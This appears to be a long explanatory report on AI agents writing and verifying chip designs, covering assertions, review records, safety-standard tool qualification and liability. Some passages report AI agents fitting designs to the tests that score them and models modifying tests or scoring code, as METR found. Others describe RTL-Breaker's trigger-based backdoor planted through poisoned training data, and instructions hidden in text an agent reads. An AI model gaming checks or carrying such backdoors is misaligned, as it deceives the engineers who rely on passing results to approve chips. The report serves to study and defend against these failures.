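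The researchers could use the bug-free original designs to reject bad assertions automatically. A company with a new design has no such reference, so an engineer has to examine each failure. The formal tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that makes the assertion fail. The engineer can follow it cycle by cycle and compare the design's behavior with the specification. In 36 of the 41 confirmed cases, the system also turned the counterexample into an ordinary simulation test, which is easier to inspect and can stay in the test suite.

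*FCP* (2026) examines assertions that pass when they shouldn't. It compares 98 properties for small hardware designs, including an arbiter and a data buffer, with trusted versions. Only 44 were equivalent. Most of the others were too strict, too weak or otherwise different, and one was missing. Under the baseline method, the faulty properties gave 56 false assurances, in which a check passed despite a violation. The rate ranged from 2 of 20 violations in one set of properties to 30 of 53 in another.

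The paper also tests ways to find bad properties, such as running them on a reference design and comparing them with properties that someone else wrote for the same requirement. In 25 tests, the researchers changed "next cycle" to "same cycle" in a correct property. One of the altered properties would have let a faulty design pass under a simpler self-check, but none did under the full method.

Asking for warnings about unclear specifications was less efficient. The method's first step found every defect the researchers planted in the specifications and three real ones they hadn't known about. But it also marked 73 to 95 per cent of its requirements as ambiguous, so an engineer would still have to reread most of them.

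### Fitting or changing the tests

Like NVIDIA's HORIZON, other agents risk fitting the tests instead of meeting the specification. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) notes that two well-known systems, MAGE and ACE-RTL, by default receive feedback from the same testbench that later scores them. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues cite a similar finding that designs repaired by another system, UVLLM, can pass the given tests without being correct in general.

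Some benchmark problems have a written specification that contradicts the testbench, so a design that follows the specification fails. The system in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation* passed none of the tests on these problems because it guarantees that its designs meet a formal version of the requirements. Simpler systems passed more often, so a higher score on these problems can reflect worse adherence to the specification.

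An agent with permission to edit the tests could also weaken them, just as a tuner could relax its own timing constraints. It could delete a failing comparison or add an assumption that makes an assertion vacuous. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some models had modified tests or scoring code in software tasks to get better results. The hardware studies above document a less serious problem, in which agents fit their designs to fixed tests. The software cases don't show how often chip-design agents would alter a check, but they are a good reason to lock the tests as well as the timing constraints.

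### Insecure circuits and poisoned data

A circuit can do everything its specification asks and also do something harmful. Suppose a chip's debug port should open only for one 32-bit password, but the RTL also accepts a second value. If engineers try a billion random passwords, the chance that they hit this value is

1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 21 per cent

Equivalence checking against a trusted design would find the second password. Trying to prove that the port opens only for the correct password would also find it, but someone has to think of writing that assertion.

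An attacker could introduce such a flaw by poisoning a model's training data. Public hardware code is scarce, so a few malicious files could make up a noticeable share of the training examples for a particular kind of circuit. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues demonstrated the attack in *RTL-Breaker* (2024) by training a model on examples that linked triggers, such as unusual words in a request, to malicious versions of a circuit. A poisoned model can write normal code when the trigger is absent, so ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the problem.

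Youngman and colleagues also warn that an attacker could hide instructions in text that an agent reads, and that a company could expose its designs by sending them to a cloud service. They cite attack success rates above 90 per cent and detection rates of only 25 to 35 per cent. They don't specify which models, attacks or circuits these figures cover, so the figures can't be applied to a particular design tool.

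### Repeating a result with another model

A company may want to regenerate part of a design years later, when the model that wrote it is no longer available. Even the same model may not produce exactly the same result twice. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran their system only once for almost every bug, so a second run might not find the same 41 bugs.

Results that combine several models may depend less on any one of them. Alvanaki and colleagues repeated their analysis four times, leaving out a different model each time. The remaining three models agreed on 27 to 29 per cent of tasks, and were right on 90 to 100 per cent of those. This experiment compared models from different companies. A new version of the same model could still write different RTL or assertions.

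The safest approach is to store the RTL, tests and assertions themselves, along with the version of the model that produced them. If a newer model later rewrites a block that is meant to keep the same function, engineers can use equivalence checking to compare the new RTL with the old. Intel used this method in 2014 to check human edits against an earlier, verified version of the design. If the function is meant to change, the two versions will differ, and engineers have to test the new behaviour separately.

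### First-silicon success

The Wilson Research Group regularly surveys chip projects for Siemens. In its 2024 survey, 14 per cent of projects reported first-silicon success, down from 24 per cent in 2022. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of the chip needed no respin. Logic and functional errors have long been the most common cause of respins in these surveys.

The decline began before EDA companies announced their agents in 2026, so those agents can't have caused it. Engineers were already using language models and learned tuners by 2024, but many other things were changing too. Chips were becoming more complex, and inexperienced companies were starting to design their own.

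A change in who designs chips could by itself lower the average success rate. Suppose experienced teams succeed 30 per cent of the time and new teams 10 per cent. If new teams grow from 20 to 60 per cent of all projects, the overall rate falls from 26 to 18 per cent. It would still fall if AI tools slightly improved both groups' results.

A rise in the next survey would be just as hard to interpret. If wealthy companies with experienced engineers adopt AI first, their projects may succeed more often for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI is instead used mainly on late or difficult projects, those projects may fail more often even when the tools help.

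## Who reviews and approves a design

GE's designers accepted their first synthesised circuit only after they could follow its gates on a schematic. By the 1990s, most engineers read the RTL and the timing constraints instead of the gates, and relied on equivalence checking to confirm that the gates matched the RTL. An engineer who works with AI agents may read only the specification, a test plan and a report of what the agent did, without opening the RTL unless something in the report looks wrong.

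A bad decision comes to light differently in each case:

| What a person reads | What covers the rest | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on a schematic | Simulation of small parts | A careful reader can see the wrong gate |
| RTL and constraints | Simulation, equivalence checking, timing analysis | A careful reader can see the wrong line, but not its effect on the layout |
| Specification, plan and agent's report | The same checks, with tests that an agent may have written | One misread sentence can affect the RTL, the tests and the report together |

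Engineers can reverse any of these mistakes before tape-out, although they may have to rerun weeks of layout. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that designs for FPGAs are often easier to reverse. Engineers can reprogram the logic of these chips after manufacture, so they can usually go back to the previous version.

### Approvals in current practice

Synopsys has said that engineers "will and must always be in the loop", but it expects customers to "reduce intervention" as they gain confidence, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers choose the checkpoints at which people inspect results, confirm decisions and redirect the work. One customer might therefore approve every stage while another lets the same agent run for days.

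Engineers also still define a chip's architecture and make the basic decisions about what it does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. ArchAgent, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, has begun to do part of that work. In two days it designed a new rule for choosing which data a processor should discard from its cache, a small, fast memory. On Google's multi-core workloads, the new rule's improvement in speed was 5.3 per cent greater than that of the best earlier rule. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that there was "still a lot of human guidance". People supplied ideas and steered the language model, which worked out the details.

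OpenAI reports in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its model rewrote parts of the RTL for AMD's flagship graphics processor. The changes improved PPA by up to 14 per cent over versions that engineers had already optimised heavily. The model used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour. AMD included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture and saved others for future chips.

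AMD's engineers could check a rewrite against the original RTL, so they could accept it without following the model's reasoning, as long as they controlled the check and its settings. The 14 per cent is OpenAI's own figure and describes the best case.

Architect Labs, a start-up, claims to need far less human involvement. According to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, its engineers wrote only a high-level instruction, and its system then designed, tested and programmed an AI accelerator called Redwood in less than two weeks. The company says its tests reached 95 per cent coverage and that the first version to leave simulation showed no errors. ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, a Finnish article about the company's plans, objects that Architect Labs doesn't say where people still make the decisive choices.

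Redwood currently runs only on an FPGA, which can be reloaded with a new design, so mistakes are easy to correct. After a change to the specification, the system had a new version running in less than 48 hours. The claim that Redwood outperforms an Nvidia product is a forecast for a future chip. On the FPGA, a small version produced 12.1 tokens a second at 250 MHz, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28 at 1,020 MHz. Architect Labs plans to have TSMC make the chip, and someone will then have to approve a design that can't be changed after manufacture.

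Design companies have said little in public about which steps they let an agent finish alone. Siemens' *Is Agentic IC Design the Next Big Thing?* describes a 2025 panel with managers from Google, Nvidia, NXP, onsemi and Axiro, all of whom were using agents in chip design. Their conditions for using agents were mostly about access. The agents had to run inside the company's own data centres, respect limits on who may see each project, and comply with export controls. The panel thought engineers would come to trust agents that proved reliable and whose work they could verify. Siemens sells such agents and chose the panellists, so they aren't a representative sample.

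### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose an agent speeds up a circuit by adding a register and reports that all tests passed. The reviewer still doesn't know which tests it ran, on which version of the design, or whether the new register changes what happens after a reset. Wang proposes attaching a structured record to every check. For a queue that passes data between two blocks, the record might contain:

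| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The queue loses no data between resets |
| Version | Hashes of the RTL and settings |
| Method | Formal search for a violation, limited to 50 clock cycles |
| Assumption | The sender holds its data steady while it waits |
| Result | No violation found |
| Run by | The company's verification server |
| Evidence | Location of the full log |

Reporting only "passed" would hide an important gap in the search. If the queue has room for 64 items and receives one per cycle while none leave, it can't overflow before cycle 65, so a 50-cycle search could never find the fault.

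Wang calls a record authentic if the company can trace it to an authorised run of the tool, fresh if nothing it depends on has changed since, and valid if the method and result satisfy what the company required. A genuine log of a weak test is authentic but may not be valid. If someone edits the queue's RTL, its hash no longer matches, and the company has to repeat every check that depends on that file. This works only if the list of dependencies is complete, because changing an unlisted tool setting could leave an outdated result in place.

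In Wang's scheme, the agent can read the results but can't change the rules for accepting a design. Correcting a faulty test counts as a change to the specification and needs its own approval. The paper illustrates the scheme with an artificial example and doesn't measure whether it helps engineers working with real tools.

Existing systems keep parts of such a record. Synopsys's verification agent lists its bug fixes in a manifest. RTLSquad, a research system, logs its agents' decisions, and ChipSeek-R1 shows the model's reasoning steps. Youngman and colleagues recommend having agents call tools through a standard interface, which can log each command and result as it happens. Such a log is better evidence than the model's own explanation because it records what the tool did, while the explanation is generated text that can be plausible but wrong.

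### Workload, over-reliance and skills

An agent can produce changes faster than people can review them. If it proposes 40 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes more than 13 hours. An engineer with five hours can review 15 changes carefully or spend seven and a half minutes on each of the 40. Wang warns that a team in this position may generate more candidate changes but accept fewer good ones.

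The reviewer may also stop looking closely. If 2 per cent of the changes are faulty, an engineer who approves everything without reading it is right 98 per cent of the time and can go for days without seeing a problem. A company could measure this by planting known faults among the changes, much as researchers planted bugs to evaluate OpenTitan's tests. If a reviewer caught 14 of 20 planted faults, about 30 per cent of the real ones would probably get through. At 40 changes a day, that is about one missed fault every four days. Airports already use this method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

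Researchers have published very little on how chip engineers behave in this situation, so the nearest evidence comes from software. Wang cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since, and hardware engineers have different checks, so the slowdown may not apply to them. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask engineers how much time an agent saves.

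Opinions differ on how AI will affect engineers' skills. The Siemens panel thought it would help junior designers learn faster. Youngman and colleagues expect that writing RTL and tool scripts will become less central as engineers spend more time stating what they want, setting objectives and overseeing signoff.

But oversight uses many of the same skills. Someone still has to interpret a formal tool's counterexamples, and PDAgent depended on procedures that senior engineers had written down. If junior engineers no longer debug layouts themselves, a company may eventually have nobody who can write those procedures for a new process. This risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in chip design.

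### Princeton's radio-frequency circuits

Radio-frequency chips send and receive wireless signals. At the high frequencies some 5G phones use, the shape of a piece of metal strongly affects the signal, so designers usually start from a familiar template and adjust it. With an AI system from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, engineers instead specify the behaviour they want, such as how much an amplifier should strengthen each frequency. The system then looks for a layout that produces that behaviour, without being limited to known templates.

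Sengupta wrote that the layout of one AI-designed amplifier resembled "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code", according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. He told Live Science that people "cannot really understand" the structures, as reported in *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*.

All About Circuits reports that the group made and tested several structures and circuits, including a wideband amplifier. According to Boing Boing's summary of Sengupta's account, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. But many of the algorithm's designs did not work, and Sengupta told Live Science that human designers still had to correct its mistakes. The measured chips are therefore a selection of the system's better designs, and their results don't show how often it succeeds.

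The results attracted more funding. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million to develop automated design tools from this work, with Cadence and the test-equipment maker Keysight among the partners.

If an amplifier performs well when engineers measure it, they may not need to know why its metal is shaped the way it is. Engineers judged TimberWolf's placements the same way. Live Science reports that people often can't fully understand conventional wireless chips either, so designers already work by trial and error.

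However, a measurement covers only the conditions that someone thought to test. Suppose engineers measure an amplifier at 25 °C with standard laboratory equipment connected to its output. Inside a phone, it might run at 80 °C, and a hand near the antenna changes the electrical load on it. An amplifier that was stable in the laboratory could then oscillate, producing a signal of its own. In a familiar circuit, an engineer knows which parts control stability and can choose the tests most likely to reveal a problem. With an unfamiliar layout, the engineer may have to test many more combinations of conditions. Five temperatures, five supply voltages and 20 loads make 500 combinations. A simulator can calculate most of these without a new chip, since the same physics applies to any shape, but a person still has to choose the range of conditions.

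For an amplifier, such a list can be reasonably complete. A processor's control logic has far too many possible states for that, so engineers try to prove properties of it instead. Zang and colleagues call explainability mandatory for engineers to trust agents. They also suggest that agents deliver formal properties along with the RTL, so that engineers can trust a machine-checkable proof instead of the model.

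A proof can confirm that a circuit satisfies a property even if nobody knows why the agent chose that structure. The reason matters when someone has to change the circuit. For example, without a one-line note explaining a register that looks unnecessary, an engineer might delete it and find weeks later that the agent had added it to fix a slow path.

Youngman and colleagues tried to compare progress in autonomy and explainability across 46 published systems. They defined autonomy as how independently a system runs once started, and explainability as how easily someone can trace why it made a decision. Each year, autonomy rose by 8.8 per cent of its full scale and explainability by 5.8 per cent.

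These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers ranked the systems by qualitative judgement, and one step on the autonomy scale may not equal one step on the explainability scale. The trend lines support the claim that developers have put more effort into making agents independent than into making them traceable, but they can't show how large the gap is.

### Tool rules for cars and aircraft

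ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers design tools as well as chips. A company that uses a tool on a safety-related chip rates the tool on two scales. The first is tool impact (TI). According to Siemens, TI1 applies if the company can argue that the tool can't introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 applies otherwise, including to many uses of EDA tools. The second scale, tool error detection (TD), runs from TD1, high confidence that other steps will prevent or catch the tool's errors, to TD3, low confidence.

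The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name TCL1 (tool confidence level 1) is confusing because it means the company needs the least confidence in the tool. According to Synopsys' *Meeting Auto Safety Standards with EDA Tools & IP Solutions*, tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification, which is documented evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose, but tools at TCL1 don't. The recommended qualification methods depend on the chip's safety rating, from A to D, with D the strictest.

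Suppose an agent writes new RTL for a chip that controls a car's brakes. A mistake could reach the finished chip, so the agent's impact is TI2. Its confidence level then depends on the checks that follow:

- If the same agent writes the only tests, it may repeat its own misreading in them. The company can't be confident of catching the error, so detection is TD3, the agent is at TCL3, and the company has to qualify it.
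- If a separate team writes tests and assertions from the requirements, and a formal tool proves the assertions, the company may be able to argue for TD1. The agent is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification.

The second argument fails if the assertions leave out important requirements. It is easier to make when an agent only rewrites existing RTL, as at AMD, because equivalence checking compares everything the two versions compute. The company then relies more on the checking tool and has to assess it too, because a bug in it could hide the agent's error. Validas, which sells tool qualification, warns that a company shouldn't rely on the correctness of a tool at TCL1 and must verify everything the tool produces.

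Qualifying the agent itself would be difficult. One accepted method, described by Semiconductor Engineering, relies on the company's documented history of using the tool on similar designs. Another is to test the tool. If an agent makes a mistake in one task in 1,000, the probability that it completes n tasks without a mistake is

0.999^n

This falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3,000. A company would therefore need about 3,000 tasks completed without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and the tasks would have to resemble its real work.

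A new version of the model could make that evidence obsolete. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* lists what the company has to specify before it qualifies a tool, including its identity, configuration, purpose and operating environment. The second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, before language models wrote hardware code, and has no special rules for them. But if the supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the company is no longer using the tool it tested, and would probably have to repeat the 3,000 tasks or show why the old results still apply. An independent check on the agent's output avoids most of this work, because the check doesn't depend on which model wrote the RTL.

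DO-254, the corresponding guidance for aircraft electronics, dates from 2000. It rates hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure doesn't affect safety. A tool needs no qualification if something independent checks its output. Otherwise, a design tool for hardware at levels A to C needs either a relevant record of earlier use or qualification, and the requirements are strictest at levels A and B. Under both sets of rules, an agent that writes RTL would therefore need either an independent check of its output or substantial evidence that it is reliable.

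### Who pays for a faulty chip

The signoff agreement between the design company and the factory, which Kahng describes, has no terms about who or what wrote the RTL. If an agent misreads the specification, the design company pays for the respin, just as it would for an employee's mistake.

The design company could try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Success would depend on their contract, and software suppliers commonly limit how much they have to pay. If a faulty chip injures someone, product-liability law, which varies by country, also applies.

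Several companies can contribute to one circuit. For AMD's graphics processor, OpenAI supplied the model that rewrote the RTL, Synopsys supplied the tools that checked it, and AMD decided to send the result for manufacture. If such a circuit failed, a record of the model version, the check settings and the person who approved the change would help the companies work out which of them made the mistake, though who paid for it would still depend on their contracts.
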